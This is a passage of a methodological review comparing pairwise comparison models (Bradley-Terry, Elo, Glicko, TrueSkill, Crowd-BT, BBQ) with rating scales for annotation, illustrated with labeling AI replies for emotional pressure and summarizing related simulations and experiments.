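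Centering the prior on 0 doesn't give the scores a real zero, because the prior only describes how far scores are likely to spread around some point, which the researcher calls 0. The score of 0.88 is E's estimated distance from B, and it would be the same whether B were harmless or appalling.

### Elo, Glicko and TrueSkill

Refitting the whole model after every answer is slow when answers keep arriving. Rating systems from chess and video games instead adjust only the two items in the latest comparison. The simplest is Elo, named after the chess player and physicist Arpad Elo:

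new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The expected result is the Bradley-Terry probability of a win, on a scale where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. K sets the step size and is often 32. If E and B both start at 1500, E's expected result is 0.5, so a win raises E to 1516 and lowers B to 1484. If B had started 400 points ahead, E's expected result would have been 0.09 and E would have gained 29 points.

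Aczel and colleagues point out that Elo is closely related to fitting Bradley-Terry by gradient steps. For a win, "result − expected result" is 1 − s(z), the same term that raises E's score in the Bayesian equation. But Elo doesn't track uncertainty, so B's score moves by the same amount whether B has had three comparisons or three hundred.

The statistician Mark Glickman developed Glicko in the 1990s, and Microsoft built TrueSkill to match Xbox players. Both systems store a mean and a standard deviation for each item. TrueSkill uses normally distributed noise, as Thurstone did. The table shows what each system does when E, a new reply, beats B, a reply with a long record. The figure after ± is the standard deviation.

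| System | E (new) | B (long record) |
|---|---|---|
| Elo, K = 32 | 1500 → 1516 | 1500 → 1484 |
| Glicko | 1500 ± 350 → 1675 ± 248 | 1500 ± 50 → 1495 ± 50 |
| TrueSkill | 25 ± 8.3 → 30.4 ± 6.4 | 25 ± 1.2 → 24.9 ± 1.2 |

Glicko works with precision, which is 1 divided by the variance. E starts with a precision of 1/350², or 8.2 millionths. One comparison with an evenly rated, well-known opponent adds 8.1 millionths, so the variance roughly halves and the standard deviation falls to 248. E's rating then moves by

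248² × 0.00576 × 0.988 × (1 − 0.5) = 175

where 0.00576 converts the units and 0.988 is a small discount for the remaining doubt about B. B's own variance is tiny, so the same formula moves B by only 5 points.

TrueSkill first combines the uncertainty about E (8.3), the uncertainty about B (1.2) and the noise in the two impressions (4.2 each by default) into a total uncertainty of √(8.3² + 1.2² + 4.2² + 4.2²) = 10.3. It then raises E's mean by E's variance divided by this total, times a surprise factor. The factor is 0.80 when the two means are equal and shrinks toward 0 as the win becomes more predictable. E's mean therefore rises by 8.3² / 10.3 × 0.80 = 5.4.

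These systems suit players, whose skill changes and whose matches arrive one at a time. The text of a reply doesn't change. A researcher who already has all the answers has little reason to process them in sequence, because the final ratings would then depend partly on the order of the answers.

### Estimating each annotator's reliability

So far every answer counts equally, including answers from people who click at random. Crowd-BT, the model that Chen and colleagues introduced, gives each annotator a reliability η, the probability that the annotator agrees with the true order of a pair. If p is the Bradley-Terry probability that D beats C, then

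P(annotator picks D) = η × p + (1 − η) × (1 − p)

With p = 0.67, an annotator with η = 0.9 picks D 64% of the time. An annotator with η = 0.5 picks D 50% of the time whatever the scores are, so those answers don't affect the fit. An annotator with η near 0 gets most pairs backward, perhaps after misreading the instructions, and the model in effect reverses the answers.

Chen and colleagues tested Crowd-BT on 491 documents with known reading levels from grade 1 to grade 12. On a crowdsourcing platform, 624 people made 12,728 judgments about which of two passages was harder. Crowd-BT's scores put 69.8% of document pairs in the right order, compared with 68.2% for plain Bradley-Terry. A faster version of Crowd-BT that updates after each answer got 68.2%, and TrueSkill got 67.2%. Modeling reliability helped only a little because most of the annotators were good, and about half were perfect by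 the model's estimate. In a simulation where annotators agreed with the true order only two-thirds of the time on average, modeling reliability raised accuracy from 80% to 87%.

Aczel and colleagues built a more cautious model, BBQ. Its reliability parameter q is the probability that an annotator makes an informed judgment, and otherwise the annotator flips a coin:

P(annotator picks D) = q × p + (1 − q) × 1/2

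The lowest possible q is 0, and BBQ ignores an annotator with that value, so it never reverses anyone's answers. The fitting method alternates between scoring the items and estimating how likely each answer is to be informed. For an annotator with q = 0.8, an answer with 95% probability under the current scores gets a weight of 0.88, and one with 5% probability gets 0.29.

Aczel and colleagues tested BBQ on comparisons of compressed images by a mix of screened and unscreened raters. They resampled the comparisons many times and checked how often each method ranked the same image first as in the full data. BBQ did so 99.3% of the time, Crowd-BT 85.3%, and a Bayesian Bradley-Terry model that treats all raters alike 75.1%. The ranking as a whole hardly improved, with an average Kendall's tau (a rank correlation that is 1 when two rankings match) of 0.927 for BBQ and 0.924 for the model that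 treats raters alike. With screened raters only, all three methods ranked the same image first at least 98% of the time. The methods differed most with unscreened raters only, where the rate was 62% for BBQ, 33% for Crowd-BT and 24% for the model that treats raters alike.

Resampling measures reliability, since it compares each method with its own full-data ranking. But on the data from unscreened raters, only BBQ ranked the uncompressed original as the best image, which bears on validity.

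Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, adapt the idea to juries of model judges. Their model, BT-sigma, divides the gap between two scores by a number σ for each judge:

P(judge prefers D to C) = s((z_D − z_C) / σ)

For a gap of 0.69, a judge with σ = 0.5 should prefer D with probability 80%, and a judge with σ = 2 with probability only 59%. The method uses the probabilities that judges assign to each answer, so it works only with judge models that expose them. It has no prior, so it is a maximum-likelihood version of the Bayesian models.

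Qian and colleagues had eight small open-weight models compare news summaries and correlated the resulting rankings with human scores. The average rank correlation was 0.505 for BT-sigma, 0.494 for a Bradley-Terry model fitted to the judges' averaged probabilities, 0.484 for Crowd-BT and 0.473 for Bradley-Terry fitted to plain wins and losses. The best single judge, Gemma-2-9B, reached 0.504. So BT-sigma was useful mostly because it matched the best judge without anyone having to know which judge that was.

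### Unreliable annotators and minority readings

These models have no independent measure of the truth, so they estimate each annotator's reliability from how well that person's answers fit a common ranking, which comes mainly from the majority. Chen and colleagues simulated a crowd whose members agreed with the true order only a third of the time on average. With every annotator initially assumed reliable, Crowd-BT got 11% of pairs right, worse than plain Bradley-Terry's 17% and close to a perfectly reversed ranking. When the researchers set the starting reliabilities using five pairs with known answers, accuracy rose to 90%.

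Unlike reading levels and simulated scores, emotional pressure and manipulativeness mostly don't have known answers, so a researcher who writes five "known" answers for them is defining the construct. That may be worth doing, but the estimated reliability then measures agreement with the researcher's definition.

An annotator who disagrees with the rest only about E, reading it as a veiled threat rather than a clumsy remark, loses little weight. The risk is greater for an annotator who defines the construct differently. If most annotators judge manipulation by how harsh a reply sounds and a few count only hidden influence, the few will disagree with the majority on many pairs. BBQ would discount their answers as guesses, and Crowd-BT might reverse them, treating their judgment that a reply is covertly manipulative as evidence that it's mild. Qian and colleagues acknowledge the same limit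 for model judges, since without outside labels nothing distinguishes a consistent but biased majority from a correct minority. For example, eight judges that all favor longer replies would all appear reliable.

Mixture models are an alternative that keeps the minority interpretation. They assume annotators belong to a few hidden groups, and they estimate separate scores for each group. According to Fang and colleagues, such models are hard to fit, and different sets of scores can sometimes explain the same data equally well. But with two groups, at least five items and comparisons of every pair, the data almost always determine the scores. Researchers can avoid guessing at the groups by recording who gave each answer and asking annotators what they mean by manipulation.

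### Choosing the next pair

A posterior also shows where another answer would help most. The information gained from a single comparison is proportional to p(1 − p), which peaks when each item has a 50% chance of winning. A researcher learns almost nothing from comparing E with "Good night", since nearly everyone will pick E. If E wins 97% of the time, the comparison yields only 12% of the maximum information. Another answer also helps more when a reply's score is still uncertain, because it barely moves the score of a reply that already has many answers.

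Chen and colleagues combine these considerations. For every possible pair and annotator, their method calculates how far each answer would shift the posterior and weights the shifts by the probability of each answer. It then chooses the pair and annotator with the largest expected shift. It gives extra weight to learning about the annotator, so it sometimes assigns an easy pair as a test. On the reading-level data, the method reached an accuracy of 0.63, which is 90% of the best accuracy (0.70), with 3% of the labeling cost. This is a modest improvement over guessing, which gets 0.50.

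The best rule for choosing which pair to ask about depends on how noisy the judgments are. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations in which asking about the pair with the least predictable outcome recovered the ranking best at low and moderate noise. At the highest noise level, choosing the pair expected to spread the scores furthest relative to their uncertainty worked better.

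### How adaptive pairing inflates reliability

Schools and exam boards have the most experience with adaptive pairing, in which earlier results determine the next pair. Kimbell (2021), in *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool*, recounts a trial in which 28 judges ranked 357 design portfolios using less than 6% of the possible pairs. The scores had a standard deviation of almost 3, and the average uncertainty of a score was 0.67, a ratio of 4.45. The usual reliability statistic, scale separation reliability, follows from that ratio:

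reliability = 4.45² / (1 + 4.45²) = 0.95

The formula is valid only if the spread of the scores is real. If the pairing method had stretched the scores to twice their true spread, with the same uncertainty, the correct figure would be 0.83.

Tom Bramley of Cambridge Assessment argued that adaptive pairing stretches the scores. If annotators compare 16 identical copies of "Good night", they can only guess which copy is worse. Suppose the first round pairs copies at random, and the next three pair winners with winners and losers with losers. After four rounds one copy has won every time, and its last win was against a copy that had also won its first three. The Bradley-Terry model gives more weight to a win over an opponent with a strong record, so the identical copies end up with scores that are far apart. Bramley and Wheadon (2015) simulated adaptive judging in *The reliability of Adaptive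 Comparative Judgment* and obtained reliabilities above 0.8 from random data.

Critics replied that the simulations didn't resemble real judging, so Bramley and a colleague collected real data, which Hamilton and Tawn reanalyzed. Examiners compared the same 150 essays once with adaptive pairs and once with random pairs. The published scores had a standard deviation of 4.65 with adaptive pairs and 1.77 with random pairs. When the researchers pooled all the data, with more than twice as many judgments per essay, the standard deviation was 1.52. The reliability statistic was higher for the adaptive data alone than for the pooled data. If it measured how precisely the judgments determined the scores, it should have been higher for the pooled data.

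Kimbell, who led the project that produced the adaptive system, says its developers accepted the criticism. Their own simulations showed that the inflation was worst in the first ten rounds and with inconsistent judges, but that with expert judges, adaptive pairing reached a given true reliability up to ten rounds sooner than random pairing. The original system aimed for a gap of 0.67 between paired items, or odds of 2 to 1. To avoid pairing the closest items, the developers now advise a gap of at least 1.5 for 15 rounds, or at least 2.5 for 12 rounds, before trusting the reliability figure. Kimbell reports that Bramley agreed that 15 rounds with a gap of 1.5 would remove the inflation, but asked whether adaptive pairing was still worth it.

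Adaptive pairing often gains little when labeling AI replies. A pair whose scores are 1.5 apart yields at most 60% of the maximum information. If the true scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.9, which Bramley considers realistic, random pairs already average about 50%. The safeguards also need more data than many projects have. *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, a meta-analysis of 101 datasets by Kinnear, Jones and Davies, suggests that about ten comparisons per item are generally enough for reliable scores, according to a summary by Jayasinghe and colleagues. A project with that budget would stop before reaching either minimum number of rounds. Adaptive pairing helps more when the replies range from harmless to extreme, because random pairing then wastes most comparisons on obvious cases.

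A researcher who uses adaptive pairs can correct some of the stretching afterward. The standard penalty in educational software reduced the spread of the adaptive essay scores only to 3.76. Hamilton and Tawn reduced it to 1.91 by adding a small fraction of an imaginary win in each direction between every pair of essays. A stronger version brought it to 1.43, close to the pooled figure, but shrank the scores from random pairs too much. Hamilton and Tawn also propose a bootstrap correction, which estimates the bias by simulating the whole procedure. They couldn't apply it to the essays because the details of the pairing algorithm were unavailable, which is a good reason for labeling projects to publish theirs.

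Jayasinghe and colleagues include some random pairs in the schedule and prove that the scores then converge on the true ones as comparisons accumulate. They also propose a reliability measure based on the posterior, which rose with accuracy in their simulations. However, the measure isn't an independent check on the scores, because it comes from the same model and answers.

The most direct check is to have two separate teams label the same items and correlate their scores. In two studies of mathematics work that Kimbell describes, the reliability statistic was around 0.9 and the two teams' rankings correlated at 0.86 and 0.87. In a study of International Baccalaureate essays, the statistic was 0.95 but the correlation was only 0.64.

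## Statistical theory and simulation on when comparing beats rating

A researcher can always turn ratings into comparisons. If an annotator gives C a 4 and D a 6, then D ranks above C, but nobody can recover the 4 and the 6 from the answer "D". More generally, by the data-processing inequality in information theory, no calculation on a set of data can add information about whatever produced the data. This seems to imply that ratings are always at least as useful as comparisons.

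The argument depends on the assumption that an annotator's direct comparison would match the one derived from their ratings. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, reject this assumption because people don't seem to compare two items by rating each one and checking which number is larger. In their crowd-work experiments, direct comparisons usually contained fewer errors than comparisons derived from ratings. The data-processing inequality applies within a single dataset, but ratings and direct comparisons are separate datasets. A comparison can therefore be more useful than a pair of ratings, despite being coarser, if it is accurate enough.

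### How error shrinks with more labels

To find out how accurate is enough, Shah and colleagues calculated the minimax error of each format, which is the error of the best possible scoring method in the case that is hardest for it. Both formats get n labels for d items. A rating is the item's true score plus random noise with standard deviation σ_c. Each item gets n/d ratings, and averaging them leaves an expected squared error per item of

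rating error = σ_c² × d/n

For comparisons they used Thurstone's Case V, with noise σ_o in each comparison and the labels spread evenly over all pairs. They didn't find the exact error, but they proved that it lies between two limits:

0.0008 × κ × σ_o² × d/n ≤ comparison error ≤ (5/κ²) × σ_o² × d/n

Here κ is p(1 − p), where p is the chance that an item at the top of the allowed range of scores beats one at the bottom. κ is at most 1/4 and shrinks as the range widens relative to the noise.

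Both errors are proportional to d/n, so doubling the labels halves the error in either format. Comparisons don't fall further behind ratings as the number of items grows, even though each comparison yields at most one bit. With enough labels, the better format depends only on the two noise levels and the spread of the scores. Shah and colleagues proved a more general version in 2015 and showed that asking annotators to pick the top item from a small set instead of a pair changes the constants but not the rate.

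The constants are too loose to settle any practical case. The upper limit is 6,250/κ³ times the lower one, a factor of at least 400,000. If the scores range from −1 to 1 and σ_o is 1, then κ is 0.022 and the factor is about 570 million. Ratings must then be more than 100 times as noisy as comparisons before the theorem guarantees that comparing is better, and their noise must be below about 0.4% of the comparison noise before it guarantees that rating is better. In the 2015 simulations with these settings, the comparison error was never more than about nine times d/n. Shah and colleagues left the exact boundary for future work.

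### Two labels for two items

A rougher calculation gives more usable numbers. Suppose a researcher has two labels to spend on estimating the gap between two replies. With one rating each, the variance of the estimated gap is 2σ², where σ is the rating noise in logits, the units of Bradley-Terry scores. With two comparisons, each one supplies information p(1 − p), and the variance is 1 divided by the total:

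variance = 1 / (2p(1 − p))

This formula is a large-sample approximation. With only two comparisons, one item often wins both, which makes the estimated gap infinite, so the formula is better read as the rate at which variance falls as labels are added. With 200 labels instead of two, both variances are 100 times smaller, and the choice between formats doesn't change.

| Gap in logits | Chance that the more intense reply wins | Variance from two comparisons | Comparing is better if σ exceeds |
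|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 0.69 (D and C) | 67% | 2.3 | 1.06 |
| 1.39 (D and B) | 80% | 3.1 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 95% | 11.1 | 2.35 |

Comparing two replies works better than rating them when they are close, but wastes effort when the difference is obvious. The gap at which rating becomes better depends on σ, the standard deviation of the noise in a rating. In the Bradley-Terry model, the noise in a single impression has a standard deviation of 1.28. If annotators report that impression on a fine scale, σ is also 1.28, and comparing is better for gaps below about 1.5 logits. If a different annotator rates each reply, and annotators' strictness varies with a standard deviation of 1, σ rises to 1.63 and comparing is better for gaps below about 2.1 logits.

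That calculation counts labels, but a comparison requires the annotator to read two replies. For the same amount of reading, the researcher could collect four ratings, which would cut the variance from 2σ² to σ². With σ at 1.28, the ratings would have a variance of 1.6, lower than that of even the closest comparisons. Counting labels is reasonable for one-line goodbyes, which take little time to read. With long conversations, reading is most of the work, and ratings look better.

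One compromise is to rate first and compare later. Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, developed a method for picking the top few items from a large pool, which would suit a search for the ten most manipulative replies. It tends to use thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings early on to find the contenders, then comparisons to separate them. In simulations it outperformed the few existing alternatives. They warn that a program designed only to reduce uncertainty would collect too many ratings. Ratings help estimate the whole pool's average level, which makes every score more certain but doesn't help pick the top items. However, a researcher who wants to know how many replies exceed a cut-off needs that average level.

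### Learning from indirect comparisons

With more than two items, comparing one pair also helps to estimate the gaps between other pairs. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, analyze this by treating the comparisons as an electrical network. Each compared pair is joined by a wire whose conductance is the number of comparisons times p(1 − p), where p is the probability that one item beats the other. In large samples, the variance of the estimated gap between two items is roughly the electrical resistance between them.

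In the earlier example, annotators compared each pair of B, C and D 15 times. The direct wire between D and B has a conductance of 15 × 0.16 = 2.4, which alone would give the gap a standard deviation of 0.65. The route through C has two wires in series, each with a conductance of 3.33, for a combined conductance of 1.67. Together, the two routes have a conductance of 4.07, which lowers the standard deviation to 0.50.

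Long chains have high resistance, so they make poor designs. Shah and colleagues showed in 2015 that if annotators compare each item only with its neighbors in a list, the error grows faster with the number of items than it would under a better design. The same happens when a single pair connects two large groups. Comparing every pair gives the slowest possible growth in error, as does comparing each item with a few others in a well-connected network, or comparing every item with one common item. The common item should have middling intensity, so that the results aren't too one-sided to be informative.

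### Ratings with personal cut-offs

The theorem treats rating errors as random noise that averages out. *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser, 2025) instead assumes that annotators agree on the order of the items and make no errors, but that each one answers yes or no according to a personal cut-off that the researcher doesn't know. Only an annotator whose cut-off lies between two items gives them different answers. If two replies score 0.50 and 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the cut-offs are spread evenly across it, one annotator in 100 does so.

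Under these assumptions, a near-perfect ranking of n items requires a number of annotators proportional to n², while sorting them with error-free comparisons requires about n log n comparisons. For 1,000 items, that is on the order of a million annotators versus about 10,000 comparisons. A seven-point scale has six cut-offs, which reduces the number of annotators by a factor of six.

This result decisively favors comparisons only if the goal is a near-perfect ranking. With 1,000 annotators for 1,000 items, the formula of Villemaud and colleagues puts the average uncertainty at no more than about two places per item, and reaching that level takes only on the order of n log n yes-or-no answers. Annotators of emotional pressure disagree about the order, so a ranking accurate to two places in 1,000 would already be more precise than the construct can support.

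Ratings on inconsistent scales also contain information that rankings derived from them lose. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, consider two reviewers who each score one of two items, assigned at random. Because neither reviewer sees both items, there is no ranking to use, and a method based on rankings can only guess. They propose choosing the item with the higher score with a probability that rises with the difference between the scores, for instance

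probability = ½ × (1 + difference / (1 + difference))

The strict annotator 1 would give C a 3 and D a 4, and the lenient annotator 2 would give C a 5 and D a 6. If annotator 1 gets C and annotator 2 gets D, the scores differ by 3 in the right direction, and the rule picks D 87.5% of the time. If the assignment is reversed, the scores differ by 1 in the wrong direction, and the rule picks D 25% of the time. The average is 56%, which is better than guessing. Wang and Shah prove that the rule always beats guessing as long as each reviewer gives higher scores to better items, however distorted the reviewer's scale. But the advantage can be tiny, and they exclude quick crowd tasks, where people's scores may not match how they would rank the items directly. Their result gives researchers who already have ratings a good reason to keep the numbers, but it doesn't show that collecting ratings is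 better than collecting comparisons.

Finer answers can also make a ranking worse. In the simulations of *When Less Is More* (2025), converting graded comparisons into plain wins and losses improved rankings based on simple counts, especially when the grades were noisy. An ideal analysis of the graded answers would do at least as well as one that used only wins and losses, by the data-processing inequality. The practical danger is treating "much more" as a fixed number of points.

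### A simulated crowd

Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri and colleagues (2023), in *Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error*, model annotators who differ in three ways. First, they differ in what they count. Every item has observable features, and each annotator gives each feature a personal weight:

perceived intensity = weight 1 × feature 1 + weight 2 × feature 2 + …

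One annotator might give guilt a large weight and secrecy none, while another does the reverse. Annotators also differ in their cut-offs, which affect only yes-or-no answers. They can't detect differences below a certain size, which affects only comparisons. Comparing therefore removes the error from cut-offs and adds error from undetected differences, but it doesn't change the weights annotators use.

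The researchers simulated 100 annotators and 512 items with normally distributed true scores. Items with above-average true scores were the true positives. In one method, three annotators voted yes or no on each item and the majority decided. In the other, annotators compared random pairs, and items with above-average Elo ratings counted as positive. The researchers measured accuracy with the F1 score, which has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of flagged items that are true positives with the share of true positives that the method flags.

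The advantage of comparisons grew as the cut-offs became more varied. When the variation came from perception, or from spammers who answered at random, the two methods did equally well with equal numbers of labels, and comparisons did better only as the researchers added more of them while keeping three votes per item. That advantage therefore partly reflects the extra labels. In a separate test with widely varied cut-offs and equal numbers of labels, comparisons still beat majority votes, though by a slightly smaller margin, when each item got more than three votes.

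Accuracy improved when annotators couldn't detect small differences, because they could answer "equal", which pulled the ratings of similar items together. Accuracy peaked when the smallest detectable difference was 0.8 standard deviations of the true scores. When it was much larger, annotators answered "equal" too often for their answers to be informative.

The researchers also gave half the items an irrelevant feature, such as a poster's race in a profile photo, that influenced most annotators' judgments. Both methods reproduced the bias, but majority voting exaggerated it more.

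Majority voting is a weak baseline because it reduces each item's answers to a single yes or no. The researchers didn't test seven-point ratings or an ordered-response model that estimates each annotator's cut-offs, either of which could have narrowed the gap.

### The number of comparisons needed

A researcher who picks pairs at random needs far fewer comparisons than one who covers every pair. The main risk is missing an item. With 1,000 items and 3,450 random comparisons, each item appears 6.9 times on average, but about one item still never appears. The average number of appearances needed to avoid this grows with the logarithm of the number of items, N, so the total number of comparisons grows as N log N. Han and colleagues prove that if the number of comparisons exceeds this level by a further logarithmic factor, all the estimated gaps between items converge on the true ones, even when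 some pairs are much more likely to be chosen than others. A schedule that shows every item equally often needs fewer comparisons to include them all.

Covering every item doesn't guarantee accurate labels. Narimanzadeh and colleagues ran a pilot in which crowd workers compared 41 Twitter conversations about climate, judging which showed more disagreement. Each of the 820 pairs got two answers. They then checked how well smaller random samples reproduced the labels from the full set. They estimate that reaching an F1 of 0.8 on 1,000 conversations would take about 16,000 comparisons. At the 20 cents they paid per comparison, that would cost $3,200. Three votes per conversation would take only 3,000 answers.

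The estimate assumes N log N growth, which the researchers observed in simulations and in the pilot but didn't prove. The pilot is weak evidence for this growth rate because the logarithm changes little over so few items, from 3.0 for 20 items to 3.7 for 41. If the number of comparisons per item stayed the same as for 41 conversations, 1,000 conversations would need about 8,600 comparisons. Like other resampling results, the F1 here reflects reliability, not validity.

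Haak and Schaer (2025), in *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification*, looked for cheaper ways to measure linguistic bias, meaning slanted wording or framing. They simulated 1,000 texts with bias scores from 1 to 1,000. Simulated annotators ordered a pair correctly 80% of the time when the scores were 90 points apart, and up to 99% for larger gaps. In some runs, the annotators also consistently misjudged 50 or 200 texts by 200 points.

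| Scheme | Cost, in pairwise comparisons | Rank correlation with true scores |
|---|---|---|
| 24 rounds of pairs | 12,000 | 0.92 |
| 24 rounds, dropping the highest and lowest texts as rounds progress | 4,759 | 0.89 |
| 3 rounds of ranking lists of ten | 1,500 | 0.93 |

Haak and Schaer found that Bradley-Terry scores were more accurate than Elo ratings in every setup, and that pairing texts with similar scores beat random pairing. They checked the results against known scores, so the inflated reliability that adaptive pairing can cause doesn't explain the advantage over random pairing.

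Lists take few comparisons partly because of how Haak and Schaer count them. Three rounds produce 300 lists, and each list orders 45 pairs, for 13,500 pairs in all. They count each list as five comparisons because it contains as many texts as five pairs. That makes sense for a language model priced by length, but a person sorting ten texts needs at least 22 pairwise decisions in the worst case, even without mistakes. Shah and colleagues also cite advice to compare no more than seven options at a time.

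On real data, the advantage over ratings nearly disappeared. Haak and Schaer had GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, rank 3,673 news sentences in lists of ten. The resulting labels matched trained experts' labels with an F1 of 0.81, compared with 0.79 when the model judged each sentence directly. On Reddit posts with graded labels, both methods had a correlation of 0.54.

### When the assumptions decide the winner

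Simulated annotators make only the errors that researchers give them, so changing those errors can change which method performs better. Narimanzadeh and colleagues put the true cut-off at the average item, which is also where their Elo method divides positive from negative. If only the top 5% of replies were manipulative, flagging every reply above the average would flag ten times as many as it should, for an F1 of 0.18, even with a perfect ranking. Majority votes could do much better if annotators' cut-offs centered on the true one.

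The simulations also assume that there is one true order to recover, so they don't cover a crowd split between secrecy and pressure. They take as an input how consistently people judge in each format, so they can't show whether people judge emotional pressure more consistently by comparing than by rating. Shah and colleagues recommend measuring the noise first by collecting a few labels in both formats for items with known answers. Emotional pressure has no known answers, so a researcher can instead collect labels from two separate groups for each format and check which format's two orders agree more closely for the same annotator time.

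## Experiments in which people label the same items both ways

Only experiments can show whether people judge more consistently by comparing than by rating. A fair experiment uses the same items and the same amount of annotators' time for both formats, and evaluates both sets of labels the same way. Few experiments do all of this. Comparisons do better in most experiments, but usually by less than the headline figures suggest, and ratings sometimes did better when people labeled emotions in tweets.

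### Ordering errors and speed

In 2014, Shah and colleagues gave crowd workers seven tasks, such as estimating ages from photographs and rating advertising taglines. They randomly assigned each task's 100 workers either to give every item a number or to say which of two items had the larger value. To score both formats the same way, they converted the numbers into orderings. In the five tasks where they knew the right order, they counted a tie between two numbers as half an error, the same as the average error from guessing. The taglines and search results had no right order, so for those the table shows how often workers disagreed with each other.

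| Task | Errors, comparing | Errors, rating | Time, comparing | Time, rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
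| Quality of taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |

Comparing produced fewer errors in every task, but the size of the gap varied widely. People who said which of two distances was longer were right 83% of the time, while people who estimated the distances as numbers ordered the pairs barely better than chance. The gap was two percentage points for judging taglines, which is the task most like labeling emotional pressure because people had to weigh originality, clarity and relevance with no right answer.

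The times are for the whole task. The comparison version showed the questions in pairs, so its workers probably gave fewer answers and saved less time per answer than the totals suggest. Fewer errors per answer also don't guarantee more accurate scores. When Shah and colleagues fitted scores to their data, comparisons gave the more accurate estimates only in tasks where the comparison error rate was low enough.

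### Best-worst scaling at equal effort

The experiment in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2017) did the most to popularize best-worst scaling for labeling text. Crowd workers labeled 3,207 English words and short phrases by how positive or negative they were. In one format, 20 workers rated each term from −4 to 4. In the other, ten workers answered each of 6,414 best-worst questions, which placed every term in eight different sets of four. Workers gave about 64,000 labels in each format.

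The average split-half correlation was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings. The gap was wider with fewer labels. Best-worst scaling reached 0.95 with three labels per term in each half, while ratings needed ten.

A best-worst label takes more effort than a rating, though, because the worker has to read four terms and make two choices. At three best-worst labels per term, workers read 12 terms for every term they scored, compared with ten for the ratings, so the best-worst method didn't reduce reading. It still appears to have saved some time. *A Comparison of Emotion Annotation Approaches for Text* (2018) used time stamps to estimate that a best-worst label took about twice as long as a rating on this word list, so three best-worst labels would take about 60% as long as ten ratings. For tweets, the same analysis estimated that a best-worst label took three to three and a half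 times the effort of a rating. If the reliability figures carried over to tweets, the saving would be roughly zero.

The split-half test also favors best-worst scaling for a reason unrelated to effort. Both halves contained the same sets of four, answered by different people. A term's score depends partly on which terms it is grouped with, and because the groupings were identical in both halves, their chance effects inflated the measured reliability. A term exactly in the middle of the list will be the most positive in a random set of four one time in eight, and the least positive one time in eight. Over eight sets, this chance variation alone gives its score a standard deviation of 0.18 on a scale from −1 to 1. If each half had used its own random sets, even workers who always agreed on the order would have produced scores that correlated at only about 0.90. So the 0.98 and the 0.95 don't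 measure the same thing, and ratings might have come out ahead in a stricter test of the simple counting method. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model instead of counting should reduce the problem.

This matters most for terms of similar intensity, where best-worst scaling seemed to do best. For 83 positive phrases containing a negation, such as "nothing wrong", the split-half correlation was 0.79 for best-worst scaling and 0.17 for ratings. But the correlation between the two formats' scores was −0.05. If both formats had been measuring the same order, that correlation could have been as high as about 0.5, even with such noisy ratings. Some of the order that best-worst scaling reproduced probably came from which terms happened to be grouped together for comparison.

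Best-worst scaling also had the highest agreement in *Annotating affective dimensions in user-generated content* (2021), in which 18 annotators labeled emotions in 300 Dutch tweets by rating, pairwise comparison and best-worst scaling. Its advantage was largest for dominance (how much in control the writer feels) and smallest for valence (how pleasant the feeling is). But it took much longer than the other two formats, and the researchers concluded that choosing a format means weighing quality against cost.

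In *Baby Bear*, Han and colleagues looked for a cheaper substitute for best-worst questions. They ranked Amazon reviews from most negative to most positive by repeated rounds of best-worst questions, which sorted the reviews into 27 ordered groups. They also collected ten ratings for each of 100 reviews on a slider, a seven-point scale and a blank line. The slider was the fastest, and with only one answer per review it matched the best-worst ranking more closely than the other scales did. Average ratings on the slider and the seven-point scale both correlated at 0.88 with the reviewers' star ratings. Since three rounds of best-worst questions cost three times as much as one, Han and colleagues recommend the slider for large datasets.

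They treated the best-worst ranking as the target and had only one worker answer each question. Their results therefore show that sliders come close to best-worst scaling for less money, but not which format is more reliable. Product reviews are also easy to rate, because most people can tell an angry review from a happy one. The intraclass correlation of single slider ratings (the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between reviews) was 0.74. When Han and colleagues used the slider to rate chatbot responses in short dialogues, the correlation between annotators was only about 0.3.

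### Gestures and captions

In *To Rate or Not To Rate*, Wolfert, Girard and colleagues (2021) had the same 100 people use both formats. The participants watched pairs of videos in which an avatar gestured while speaking. In one part, they chose the avatar that moved in a more human-like way or said the two were equal. In the other, they rated each video from 1 to 5. Some participants started with comparisons and others with ratings.

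Across groups of 12 people, the intraclass correlation of the average judgment was 0.77 for comparisons and 0.62 for ratings. Individual participants agreed much less, with weighted kappas (which count near misses as partial agreement) of 0.23 for comparisons and 0.14 for ratings. Averaging over people accounts for most of the difference between 0.14 and 0.62. A study that compared averaged or fitted scores from one format with individual answers from the other would therefore find a large gap even if the two formats were equally good.

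Wolfert and colleagues avoided that mistake, but they measured absolute agreement, which penalizes ratings when some participants are stricter than others. Converting the ratings into orderings first would have shown how much of the gap came from differences in strictness and how much from better judgment.

In this study, one comparison took slightly less time than two ratings (25 seconds versus 31), although participants could play both videos at once only when comparing. In both formats, the main result was that one of the systems generating the gestures was clearly worse than the full version. But the scores of individual videos had a rank correlation of only 0.46 across formats. Earlier work that Wolfert and colleagues summarize also favors comparisons. Clark and colleagues (2018) found that people judged the physical strength of men in photographs 67% faster by comparing, with results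 close to those from ratings.

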